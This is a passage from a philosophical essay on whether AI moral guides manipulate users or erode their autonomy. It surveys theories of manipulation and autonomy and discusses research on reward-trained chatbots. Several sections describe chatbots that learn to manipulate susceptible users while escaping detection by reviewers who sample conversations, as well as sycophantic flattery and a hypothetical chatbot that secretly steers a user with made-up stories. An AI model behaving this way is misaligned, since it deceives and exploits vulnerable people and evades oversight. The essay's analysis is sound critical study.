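Persuasive AI could make that less likely. A movement that could give every child a patient AI tutor and every doubter a sympathetic AI companion, all teaching the same doctrine, would probably keep more of its members. The movements that tried hardest to spread their views and keep their followers would gain the most. Over time, moral views could succeed because their supporters used AI aggressively, whether or not the arguments for those views were good.

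People who tried to protect themselves could make things worse. Parents who feared other groups' chatbots would have a reason to let their children use only a chatbot that shared the family's values. If enough families did this, groups that disagreed would rarely hear each other's reasons and would have little chance of discovering their own mistakes. They might also find it harder to cooperate on shared problems.

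The follow-up studies count against this somewhat, since the effect of a single conversation is only about 2 points after several months. But a child using a tutor every day for ten years is very different from an adult having a 14-minute conversation about public policy. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with children, and it would be hard to justify one.

A better objection is that moral progress needs persuasion too. The people who campaigned against slavery had to change many minds, and a society where nobody could be persuaded would be stuck with whatever values it had. Skilled persuaders threaten moral progress only if they can make bad arguments succeed as easily as good ones.

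In conversations about British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in people's attitudes. This is some evidence that inaccurate factual claims can persuade people, though it is only a correlation. A fact-checker could have caught those claims but can't settle a question of values, such as whether a daughter owes her father a place in her home. On such questions, people would have to rely on hearing from others who disagree.

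## When is an AI guide's influence manipulation?

A chatbot can persuade someone with a bad argument without manipulating her, since the people who trained it may have believed the argument too. It may also be able to manipulate her with good arguments. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and with coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, but they agree much less about what manipulation is.

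The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with a man who has failed to reason a friend out of her plans. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Any of these could reasonably count as manipulation. But it is hard to find one definition that covers both exaggeration, which works best if she doesn't notice it, and nagging, which she is bound to notice.

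### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They count an influence as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They reason that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other fact, so her decision is still her own.

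The standard objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, someone keeps drinking in front of a recovering alcoholic who is competing with him for a promotion, and is open about hoping for a relapse.

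Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that neither case is manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she knowingly gave in to a bad reason. This reply is fairly plausible for Janice but less so for the alcoholic, because pouring a drink isn't coercion, and "he gave in to a bad reason" leaves out that his rival deliberately exploited his addiction.

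Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then discovering it makes it disappear. On that view, a car salesman who plays on his customers' pride manipulates the customer who doesn't notice but not the one who does, although he treats both the same way. Defenders could answer that he tried to manipulate both and succeeded with one, just as a liar doesn't always deceive. That seems right, but Klenk also worries that, in practice, the account encourages governments to train the public to spot manipulation when they ought to regulate the manipulators.

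The view that manipulation must be hidden also has an odd implication for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People who had read the chatbot's instructions found the conversation more manipulative than the others did, yet on this view they were the people it manipulated least. They may only have been reporting that they had spotted an attempt. But the chatbot still influenced them, and defenders of the view would have to attribute all of that influence to reasons, good or bad.

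### Trickery and pressure

Moral persuasion often properly appeals to feeling, so manipulation can't be defined simply as influence that works on people's feelings instead of their reason. To apply the Golden Rule, people imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. Similarly, a guide might ask the daughter to imagine waking up at 81 in a room she doesn't recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative.

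In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation differently, as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should be on what matters most to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. On this trickery account, asking the daughter to imagine her father's fear is fine if he would be afraid, but manipulative if the guide knows he would settle in within a week.

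Nagging and emotional blackmail are the usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation is trickery, because they don't seem to involve a trick. A teenager who nags for a phone doesn't give his parents false beliefs. In *Manipulation*, Noggle now defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. This definition can cover more kinds of pressure, since persistent nagging can wear people down until they agree to something they would reject on reflection. But a parent who buys the phone to get some quiet may have correctly judged that the quiet is worth the price of the phone.

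Philosophers who accept the trickery account also disagree about whose standards decide what counts as a mistake. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) gives that name to accounts like Noggle's, which use the influencer's own standards. Janice's father thinks she *ought* to feel guilty for worrying her parents, so by his own standards he isn't tricking her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, by which whether he is tricking her depends on whether she really has something to feel guilty about.

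This is a serious difficulty for value guidance. To decide whether an AI guide tricked the daughter into feeling guilty about nursing homes, we would need to know how guilty a person should feel about choosing one, which is close to what she was asking. Two auditors with different views about what children owe their parents could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the guide manipulated her.

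A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. An AI guide could put similar pressure on a user who has grown attached to it by sounding hurt whenever she mentions a nursing home.

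Not all manipulation is pressure, because a swindler may put no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that *some* manipulation works this way. Manipulation could then be defined as either trickery or pressure, as Joel Rudinow more or less did in 1978. This definition covers the examples well but doesn't explain why we use one word for two different things. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that the definition is inconvenient for designers. For example, a disclaimer might deal with a hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

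### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account is about why the influencer chose a particular method. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows her the reasons she has for doing so. For example, a fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their distressed child would tell the truth if it brought in as much money. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but later changed this to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan carefully.

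The account closely fits some of the chatbots in the Levers study, because they sent whichever reply a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. Many of those replies gave people real reasons, but the chatbots would have sent bad reasons just as readily if the model had predicted they would be as persuasive.

Critics say that the account counts far too much ordinary behavior as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether an advertisement shows buyers what reasons they have to buy, and parents often use whatever works to get a toddler into a coat. Klenk accepts that such cases are manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. His reply is consistent, but it means that calling an AI guide manipulative doesn't imply that something is wrong with it. Klenk also admits a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative on his test, in which case the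 test couldn't separate legitimate systems from illegitimate ones.

Klenk's 2021 version of the account also has a gap. In that version, the manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons *for* what he wants. A guide that sincerely wanted the daughter to see every reason for home care, but kept quiet about every reason against it, would not count as manipulative.

### One recommendation, five ways

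Suppose the daughter asks an AI guide about her father, and it urges her to care for him at home. It could do this in any of these ways:

- **Open argument.** It gives her true reasons, such as his fear of nursing homes and the promise she made him, and answers her objections honestly.
- **One-sided facts.** Everything it tells her is true, but it describes infections in nursing homes and leaves out what years of lifting and broken sleep do to carers.
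- **False urgency.** It says that a grant for home carers closes on Friday. There is no such deadline.
- **Flattery.** It tells her that few people have her strength, and that a daughter like her could never hand her father over to strangers.
- **A secret sponsor.** It gives the same sound reasons as in the open argument, but a home-care agency pays for every customer it sends, and she doesn't know this.

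| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | No | Only if chosen just because it works |
| One-sided facts | Yes, if she expects balance | Yes, if meant to mislead her | No | Unclear |
| False urgency | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Flattery | Only if she doesn't see through it | Only if the praise is false or overdone | Only if the warmth depends on her choice | Almost certainly |
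| Secret sponsor | Yes | Disputed | No | Only if the sponsor would have used anything that worked |

False urgency is the only easy case. The user knows that the guide is hurrying her, but she doesn't know that the deadline is invented, so even the account of manipulation as hidden influence covers it.

A defender of a guide that gives one-sided facts might say that every answer has to leave something out and put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the fact that any list must have an order excuses a guide whose list merely happens to lean one way, but not an operator who picks the order to steer the user. The transcripts might be identical, so the verdict here depends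 on how the list came about.

The accounts disagree about flattery because she may well recognise it and enjoy it anyway. If she really is unusually strong, the praise is also true. I think most readers would find the indifference account's verdict the most convincing. Her strength may be a reason to believe she could cope, but the guide includes compliments about what "a daughter like her" would do because they work.

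The secret sponsor is the hardest case. The business ethicist Alan Strudler suggested that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it came about. By that test, the agency has manipulated the daughter only if she would change her mind on learning of the sponsorship. In that case, the trickery account would also apply, because she was mistaken to trust the guide's independence. Even if she would keep her view, the agency has hidden something she would want to know, which can be wrong without being manipulation.

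### Manipulation without a manipulator

Unlike in the earlier cases, there may be nobody to blame when software selects what an AI guide says. Suppose a developer tests two opening lines, "What matters most to your father?" and "You only get one chance to do this right", and software automatically keeps whichever brings more users back. If the second line wins, the guide will use it even though nobody decided to frighten people, and the developer may never have read it.

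This is hard to call manipulation on the trickery account, because nobody meant to induce a mistake. Susser and colleagues also require intention. Klenk, who discusses automatic testing of this kind, thinks his account does better, because the developer wanted an effective line and didn't care how it worked. Where no person's indifference explains the result, one can look at the line's function. If that function is to bring users back and doesn't include showing them reasons, the system works manipulatively whether or not it has intentions.

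Considering a guide's function may also help with Klenk's worry that all generative AI will fail his test. If developers train a guide by rewarding answers that set out the considerations clearly, then showing people reasons is part of its function. A guide built on the same model but trained to bring users back would have a different function. Klenk suggests comparing a system's answers with those it would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of manipulation. To make that comparison, someone would have to build the second system and decide which reasons are good.

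*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a chatbot's answer affects the daughter's mood, her mood affects the rating she gives, and the rating is the reward, then the chatbot has an incentive to influence her mood. Longer training horizons create more opportunities, since getting someone addicted takes more than one exchange. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive. It may also manipulate people without having one, because it learned from text in which people manipulate each other.

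Carroll and colleagues use **intent** to mean something like planning, in which the system behaves as it does because of how the behaviour serves its objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One proposal is to check whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose developers retrain the chatbot with users who give lower ratings when they feel guilty. If it stops using guilt, it was probably doing so to get higher ratings. If it continues, it may just be imitating its training text.

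**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure, partly because even the designers may not understand what the system is doing.

**Harm** is also hard to judge, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the daughter with how she was before the conversation isn't enough, because people change their minds anyway, often for the better. Researchers have tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Judging harm is even harder if the guide has changed what she cares about, because she may be worse off by her old values and better off by her new ones.

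Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four parts into a definition, and each has exceptions. For instance, changing the default on organ donation forms greatly increases the number of donors by relying on people's inertia, and it isn't obvious that this harms anyone. The four parts are more useful as separate questions, because developers can answer some of them without settling what manipulation is, such as by looking for an incentive before anyone uses the system.

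### Learning what users reward

Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings create this kind of incentive. In experiments from 2024, language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Those models are old and simulated users aren't people, so the experiments are better evidence about the training method than about the guides people use today.

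Training might teach a chatbot to manipulate only susceptible users, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that one user in fifty rates a chatbot 2 points higher when it makes them feel guilty, and everyone else rates it 1 point lower. Using guilt on everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 1, or −0.94 points, so training will discourage it. But if the chatbot can tell from what people write who is susceptible, and uses guilt only on them, the average rises by 0.02 × 2, or 0.04 points. This gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it.

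Such a chatbot would be hard to detect. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. The chatbot might treat the daughter, who is frightened and short of sleep, in a way that almost no testers ever see.

Later research suggests that real users' ratings create a similar incentive. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic advice, and Anthropic's researchers found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement. Neither finding shows that a chatbot picked out vulnerable people. Developers can also train chatbots to be less sycophantic, as Anthropic tried to do with relationship advice. On Klenk's account, a chatbot that flatters because flattery raised its ratings is manipulative even if its developers dislike the result. On the trickery account, the developers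 are guilty of manipulation only if they meant the chatbot to mislead people; otherwise they are guilty of negligence.

### Thirty-seven reasons at once

An AI may persuade people partly through the number of claims it makes. Suppose a guide gives the daughter 37 considerations in 15 minutes, about as many claims as the AI made in the experiments on British policy. She gets reasons, but she can't check most of them, so it is unclear whether the guide is persuading her rationally.

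The best argument that this is still rational persuasion starts from how much people take on trust. Patients rarely check what a doctor tells them, and readers of a long history book check almost none of its claims. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony at face value, and that this doesn't make testimony manipulative. A larger number of relevant considerations normally ought to move a person further, too. The daughter can also stop the guide and ask about any claim, which she can't do with a book. And she can judge many of the reasons that bear on her choice without looking anything up, such as whether her father would have done the same for her.

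The best argument on the other side is that an opportunity to check claims does little good if nobody could use it. In the most persuasive conversations in the Levers study, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. If three of the guide's claims settle the matter for the daughter, and each independently has a 30% chance of being inaccurate, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.7³, or about one in three, and a doctor with that record wouldn't deserve her trust.

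The length of the list is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If the guide could produce 37 points for either home care or nursing homes, depending on its instructions, then the number it produced for home care is no evidence about which is better. Some of the individual points may be good evidence, but if she is impressed by how many there are, she is making a mistake. On the trickery account, an operator who relies on that mistake is manipulating her, even if every claim is true.

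Comparing an AI guide to a book helps less than it seems to. A historian's readers can take weeks to consider an argument, and reviewers who know the subject may already have pointed out its errors. Nobody reviews a private conversation with an AI guide, and the next reply arrives before the user has finished thinking about the last one.

It seems best to judge the number of reasons an AI guide gives by how it affects a user's ability to weigh them. Ten considerations can be rational persuasion if she reads them slowly over an evening and argues with them, but thirty-seven that she skims can't fully be, because she is no longer responding to most of them as reasons. A guide might still give a long answer only because its developers wanted it to be thorough, which would be bad advice but not manipulation. It becomes manipulation when an operator chooses length because people can't check a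 long answer. One sign would be that an operator drops a short list of the strongest reasons because it persuades fewer users, despite knowing that it would help them think.

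## Can people be guided by an AI and remain autonomous?

A chatbot that never manipulates the daughter could still make her decisions for her. She might ask it every evening what she owes her father and do as it says, without working out whether she agrees. To be autonomous, she has to live by values that are her own, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions specify when a person's desires and values are her own. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which nearly every adult has and which protects people from others who want to manage their lives, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves.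 An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to take away the daughter's basic autonomy. It could more easily leave her further from the ideal, perhaps only in decisions about her father. An addicted smoker, similarly, can govern himself in everything except smoking.

### Wanting to want something

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. Suppose the daughter wants to care for her father and also wants to stop answering his calls. These are first-order desires. If she wants the first to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, and when she takes her father in, she acts on a desire that is her own. Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but other philosophers have also applied his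 account to autonomy.

It isn't obvious what endorsing a desire involves. If the daughter only has to acknowledge the desire as part of herself, she could endorse an addiction. If she has to approve of it, then a short temper she disapproves of wouldn't count as hers, though it plainly is. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do.

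Frankfurt also had to explain what makes the second-order desire her own. If she must endorse that desire too, she needs a third-order desire, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later answered that she can stop once she is satisfied, meaning she feels no restlessness or resistance when the desire moves her.

That ends the regress, but it makes the test easy for indoctrinated people to pass. If indoctrination closes people's minds to reasons against their values, they will seldom feel restless about those values. A convert to a strict sect may want to obey its leader, want that desire to move him, and be at peace. A daughter who lies awake wondering whether she is doing right by her father would do worse on the test than the convert.

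### Ann and Beth

In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a professor who formed her own values and loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth becomes Ann's psychological twin and would also pass the endorsement test. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes a similar Beth, whose manipulators make her want to study and want to have that desire.

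Ann and Beth now have the same desires and the same attitudes to those desires, so no test of their present state of mind can tell them apart. Most people still think that only Ann's values are her own. Frankfurt apparently disagreed, according to *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009). His view has some merit, because Ann didn't choose her genes or her parents either.

Other philosophers look for a hidden difference between the two women, such as Beth being unable to examine her new values critically. Weimer replies that the brainwashers needn't take that ability away. They can make the new values so central to who Beth is that she judges everything else by them and rarely thinks to judge them.

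Mele concludes that whether someone holds a value autonomously depends partly on how she came to have it. On his account, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result is now practically unable to get rid of it, that goes a long way towards showing that she doesn't hold it autonomously.

By this standard, today's chatbots probably don't undermine most adults' autonomy. The daughter reads the chatbot's arguments and can object to them. A biased writing assistant comes closer to bypassing her judgement, but nothing suggests she couldn't abandon the views she picked up from it. In the experiments on British policy, most of the chatbots' effect disappeared within months. Children are a harder case. A toddler has few abilities for an influence to bypass, which helps explain why ordinary upbringing isn't brainwashing. But the same reasoning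 would seem to excuse an AI tutor whatever values it gave a toddler.

### Learning about the hidden instruction

The philosopher John Christman also thinks history matters, but he proposed a different test. According to Weimer, Christman considers a value autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on how she came to have it.

Suppose a chatbot has convinced the daughter that a grown woman's life matters as much as her parents' claims on her. She then learns that a nursing-home chain had instructed it to favour that view. She might disown the value, as people often lose interest in a product when they learn that the friend who praised it sells it. Or she might be furious with the chain but still recognise the value as hers, because the chatbot had put into words something she had felt for years. Under Christman's test, the value is her own if she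 still recognises it as hers but not if she disowns it, even though the conversation is the same in both cases.

She may not know straight away which of these is true. Even if the chatbot's reasons were all good, the chain chose which side she heard, so she ought to listen to the other side before she answers. An experimenter who reveals a hidden incentive and immediately asks people for their opinion again is therefore using a much quicker and cruder test than Christman's.

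Weimer objects that the person's reaction comes from her present psychology, which the manipulator has changed. If Beth finds out what the dean did, she may be grateful, because her new values make her old life look like a waste of talent. Christman's test would then detect shallow influence but miss influence deep enough to change the values she judges it by.

To judge whether Beth's change is her own, it seems better to look at how it happened, and especially at whether she could have resisted it by thinking, than to ask what she would have said beforehand. The old Beth would presumably have been horrified, but a man brought up to despise foreigners might have been equally horrified to hear that he would one day marry one, and his change of heart can still be his own. Neither the earlier self nor the later one is a reliable judge.

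Timing also matters. If the daughter learns about the instruction in the first week, she can still judge it by values that the chatbot hasn't influenced. If she learns about it after ten years of nightly conversations, her approval would be much weaker evidence that the values are hers.

### Values learned from other people

Before she used the chatbot, the daughter had learned what children owe their parents from her mother, her minister and her aunts. On relational accounts of autonomy, many of them by feminist philosophers, everyone learns their values from other people, so freedom from influence can't be what makes a person autonomous. Other people also give us the abilities that autonomy requires. A child learns to question her own wishes partly because adults ask her why she wants things.

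Some philosophers add that autonomy requires a degree of actual independence. They would say that a woman who lives under her husband's command isn't autonomous, even if she freely chose the arrangement. Critics answer that this counts people as autonomous only if the theorist approves of their way of life, and it is hard to see how a nun who has vowed obedience could qualify. Paul Benson makes a more modest demand, that people trust their own ability to make decisions.

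Benson's requirement is useful for judging chatbots because a chatbot can change whether a person meets it without changing her values. Suppose all the daughter's relatives tell her that only a selfish woman would hesitate. A chatbot that takes her hesitation seriously might restore some of her confidence in her own judgement. Another might answer every worry so fluently that she stops trusting any thought she hasn't checked with it. Both could leave her values unchanged, but the second would make her less autonomous.

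Still, an influence isn't acceptable just because outside influences shape every value. Philosophers agree that brainwashing undermines autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the general distinction between influences that undermine it and ordinary ones "extremely elusive".

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that software could make people more autonomous. They start with ordinary cases in which people fail to act on their values. A man who cares about the environment throws his cup in the wrong bin because he doesn't know what it is made of. A shopper who cares about hens buys the eggs with the nicest picture on the box. To act on the values they already hold, both need more information and time than people usually have.

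Giubilini and Savulescu's AI adviser would ask the user about her principles, or infer them from her answers to questions about particular cases. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit her principles. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", so the principles remain hers. The adviser is modelled on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, it would give different advice to people with different values.

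This could serve the daughter's autonomy. Suppose she cares about her promise to her father, his safety and her marriage. The adviser scores each option from 0 to 10 on how well it protects each of these, and multiplies the scores by weights she chooses. In January, she gives the promise 50% of the weight, her father's safety 30% and her marriage 20%. In March, after a bad month, she changes the weights to 20%, 40% and 40%.

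| | Promise | Safety | Marriage | Total in January | Total in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Nursing home | 0 | 9 | 8 | 4.3 | 6.8 |

In January, the adviser can stop her from breaking an important promise just because she slept badly, which helps if she wants to live by her own principles. But the scores also involve judgements that she didn't make, such as rating care at home only a 3 for her marriage.

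Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to do more than apply the principles users give it. Moral experts would build in basic filters, for example to stop it from recommending theft or killing. It could offer ready-made sets of principles, such as a Catholic version for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires. It could draw users towards more objective moral codes, and they say it would ideally be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". Their case about autonomy is weaker for a persuader. Applying a user's principles serves her autonomy, but that doesn't justify trying to replace them. They would have to defend the persuader in some other way, such as by showing that it gives her good reasons she can reject.

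### Principles that won't stay still

The table also illustrates an objection. The adviser recommends care at home in January and a nursing home in March, and it can't determine which set of weights is really hers. The March weights may be a lapse caused by exhaustion, or she may finally be admitting how much her marriage matters to her.

Gabriels and Volkman (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object mainly to the idea of AI as an oracle that gives the right answers to moral problems. They say this idea assumes we already know many things that we are still working out, and they think this causes difficulties even for AI that only assists human judgement. The daughter may not know how much weight to give a promise against a marriage until she has to choose. If she enters a number for that weight on the first day, she is already answering the question she brought to the adviser.

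Giubilini and Savulescu's partial reply is that they expect the advice itself to make people reconsider. In their example, the AI tells someone who wants to be a utilitarian altruist that he should give away half his income. He might decide to give a third instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. This process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together is called reflective equilibrium. The reply works if people treat surprising advice as a reason to think.

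In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt that people guided by an AI will remain autonomous. They argue from moral psychology that people's values vary with time and circumstances, that this flexibility is often useful, and that there is no moment free of bias at which someone could enter her true values into the software. They also expect people to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. If the software learned from those choices, its advice would gradually come to support whatever its user already thought.

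Their first point applies less to a modern chatbot, which can ask about values again in each conversation, though stored memories could bring the problem back. Their second point fits the evidence on sycophancy, but they may overestimate how stubborn people are. In Wolff's fourth study, participants often changed a decision after reading advice that opposed it. But those dilemmas were other people's, and the daughter might be less willing to change a decision about her own father.

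Liu and colleagues also reject the claim about autonomy itself. They would say the daughter isn't advising herself, because an outside expert is advising her using a rough snapshot of her values. That argument seems too quick, since a person can consult a lawyer about her own aims and remain in charge. Liu and colleagues themselves recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what he'll hear, so choosing the adviser is part of choosing the answer, and he remains responsible for both. But he knows what priests are like, while the daughter may have little idea which way her chatbot leans, in which case she can't be said to have chosen that leaning.

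### Taking a chatbot's word for it

Moral deference means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. Few people object to deference about facts, such as why the sky is blue, which hardly anyone has checked for herself. Many philosophers think morality is different, and *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, brings together three of their reasons.

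Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding. If the daughter has only the chatbot's word that she doesn't have to take her father in, she won't know whether that is still true if he is dying and asks to spend his last month in her house. She also won't be able to explain her decision to her brother.

Iskra Fileva argues that everyone shares the work of noticing when a community's moral authorities are wrong, and that a person who always defers leaves that work to others. This argument is stronger when millions of people consult the same chatbot, because a mistake that none of them questions will spread widely.

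The third reason comes from virtue ethics, which concerns character as well as right action. Robert Howell considers someone who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right. She does what a compassionate person would do, but not out of compassion.

Defenders of deference, such as David Enoch, reply that moral mistakes hurt other people. Suppose a manager must make 20 hard decisions about her staff. She would get 12 right by herself, while a wise friend would get 15. If she relies on her own judgement in order to grow morally, three more people suffer. She could also follow her friend's advice now and try to understand it later.

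This is a good reply if she knows that the friend is wiser. But a friend's moral record is harder to check than a weather forecaster's, because nobody can judge 20 moral decisions without already having a view about the right answers. Liu and colleagues raise a version of this problem for artificial advisers. The manager has at least seen how her friend treats people. She has no comparable evidence about a chatbot, which has never had to look after a parent or dismiss an employee. So deferring to a chatbot looks harder to justify than deferring to a wise friend, even if the chatbot's advice is better.

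Landes and colleagues suggest that people can learn from an adviser without deferring to them. If a man tells his friend that it is raining, she relies on his authority, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself, and he is only what they call a source of inspiration. Even an unreliable source can inspire someone. In another of their examples, a colleague jokes that a biologist has messed up her statistics, and she thinks back over her work and realises that she has. A chatbot could likewise point out something true about the daughter's situation without being a moral expert.

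Whether a sentence from an AI acts as a command or prompts thought depends more on how the user treats it, which design can influence, than on its grammar. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a command, and a statement can start someone thinking. Landes and colleagues think an adviser programmed with the user's own values would encourage deference, because she may feel that she did her moral thinking when she set it up. The trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues are also discouraging, since people followed a recommendation about as readily without reasons as with them.

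Inspiration can also steer people, because whoever directs their attention chooses what to point out. If a chatbot draws the daughter's attention only to considerations that favour a nursing home, she can see the force of each one for herself and still reach the conclusion its operator wanted. She would understand her decision better than someone who had merely obeyed, but she would be no freer from steering. Another source of considerations can protect her against this, as can a chatbot built to question her conclusions, as in proposals for a Socratic assistant.

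### Losing the skill

If people stop making hard moral decisions for themselves, they may get worse at making them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. It matters partly because a chatbot may be unavailable or wrong. Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, so people who couldn't act justly without a machine would be diminished even if the machine never failed.

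The evidence so far comes mostly from analogies. Landes and colleagues cite research linking reliance on satellite navigation to a poorer sense of direction, but they also mention that professional Go players improved after watching how AI programs played. The players studied the programs' moves and then had to play without them, whereas a driver can follow directions without learning anything about the route. This suggests that consulting a chatbot is less dangerous than never having to decide without one.

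The analogy with driving may also exaggerate the risk. A driver who always uses navigation gets almost no practice at finding her way, but the daughter still has to decide every day whether to be patient, whom to believe and what to leave unsaid, usually with no time to consult anyone. She might still lose the ability to work through large, slow decisions, but these are rare and would give her little practice even without an AI.

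Researchers could test for deskilling by randomly assigning people to six months with a chatbot that recommends answers, a chatbot that only helps them compare reasons, or no chatbot. They would then take the chatbots away and ask everyone to judge some unfamiliar cases and explain their judgments. A drop in the quality of explanations would be better evidence of deskilling than a change in verdicts, but graders would have to reward good reasoning regardless of its conclusion.

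Freely choosing to rely on a chatbot doesn't guarantee that the reliance stays autonomous. Weimer retells Mele's story of Alice, an addiction specialist who makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. Her desire for heroin is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. Similarly, the daughter might sensibly ask a chatbot for help during the worst month of her life, and find two years later that she can't settle anything important without it.

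### Would better values excuse a bad process?

Suppose a man treats his disabled brother with contempt. For a year, a chatbot he uses for recipes secretly tries to change him with flattery and made-up stories, and he becomes kind. He is glad he changed, and his brother's life is much better.

Someone who judges by results will say that no harm was done. The brother had a claim to decent treatment and shouldn't have had to wait for an honest argument to succeed. We also don't object when parents teach a child to be kind before she can follow the reasons. Some theories of autonomy even seem to favour the chatbot. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes a view on which people are autonomous only if they can correct their values by objective or fully reasonable standards. On that view, the man's contempt may show that he wasn't autonomous to begin with.

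But having a better value is different from being able to improve one's values. The man is no better at telling good reasons from bad, and if flattery and invented stories made him kind, they could also make him cruel again. On the rival view that Reath describes, any values are consistent with autonomy as long as the person accepts them on his own, which this man didn't do. His gratitude doesn't show that he is autonomous, because the chatbot produced it along with the kindness, as the dean's brainwashers might have produced Beth's. The comparison with parents is also weak, since an adult can already consider reasons and the chatbot didn't offer him any.

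When the man learns the truth, he shouldn't go back to despising his brother. He can look for real reasons to be kind, find plenty, and so make the value his own. That still wouldn't excuse the operator, who could have offered him those reasons from the start. If the brother had been in danger and nothing honest would have worked, deceiving the man might have been justified as a way to protect the brother, but not as a way to guide the man.

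An operator also needs to be right about which values are better. Suppose a thousand people each secretly steer one friend, and each independently has an 80% chance of choosing a better value. About 200 friends will end up with worse values. If one company steers all thousand friends towards the same value, also with an 80% chance of being right, the expected number is still 200, but there is a 20% chance that all thousand end up with a worse value. Few people around them would then still hold the old value and be able to argue for it.

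## What keeps AI guidance open to challenge?

A company that steers a thousand people towards the same value may have picked the wrong one, and those people can find that out only if they can still question it. Some proposals for keeping AI guidance open to challenge restrict the chatbot, either by having it ask questions instead of making recommendations or by requiring it to be truthful. Others involve warning the user, and a few laws forbid certain kinds of influence.

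### A chatbot that only asks

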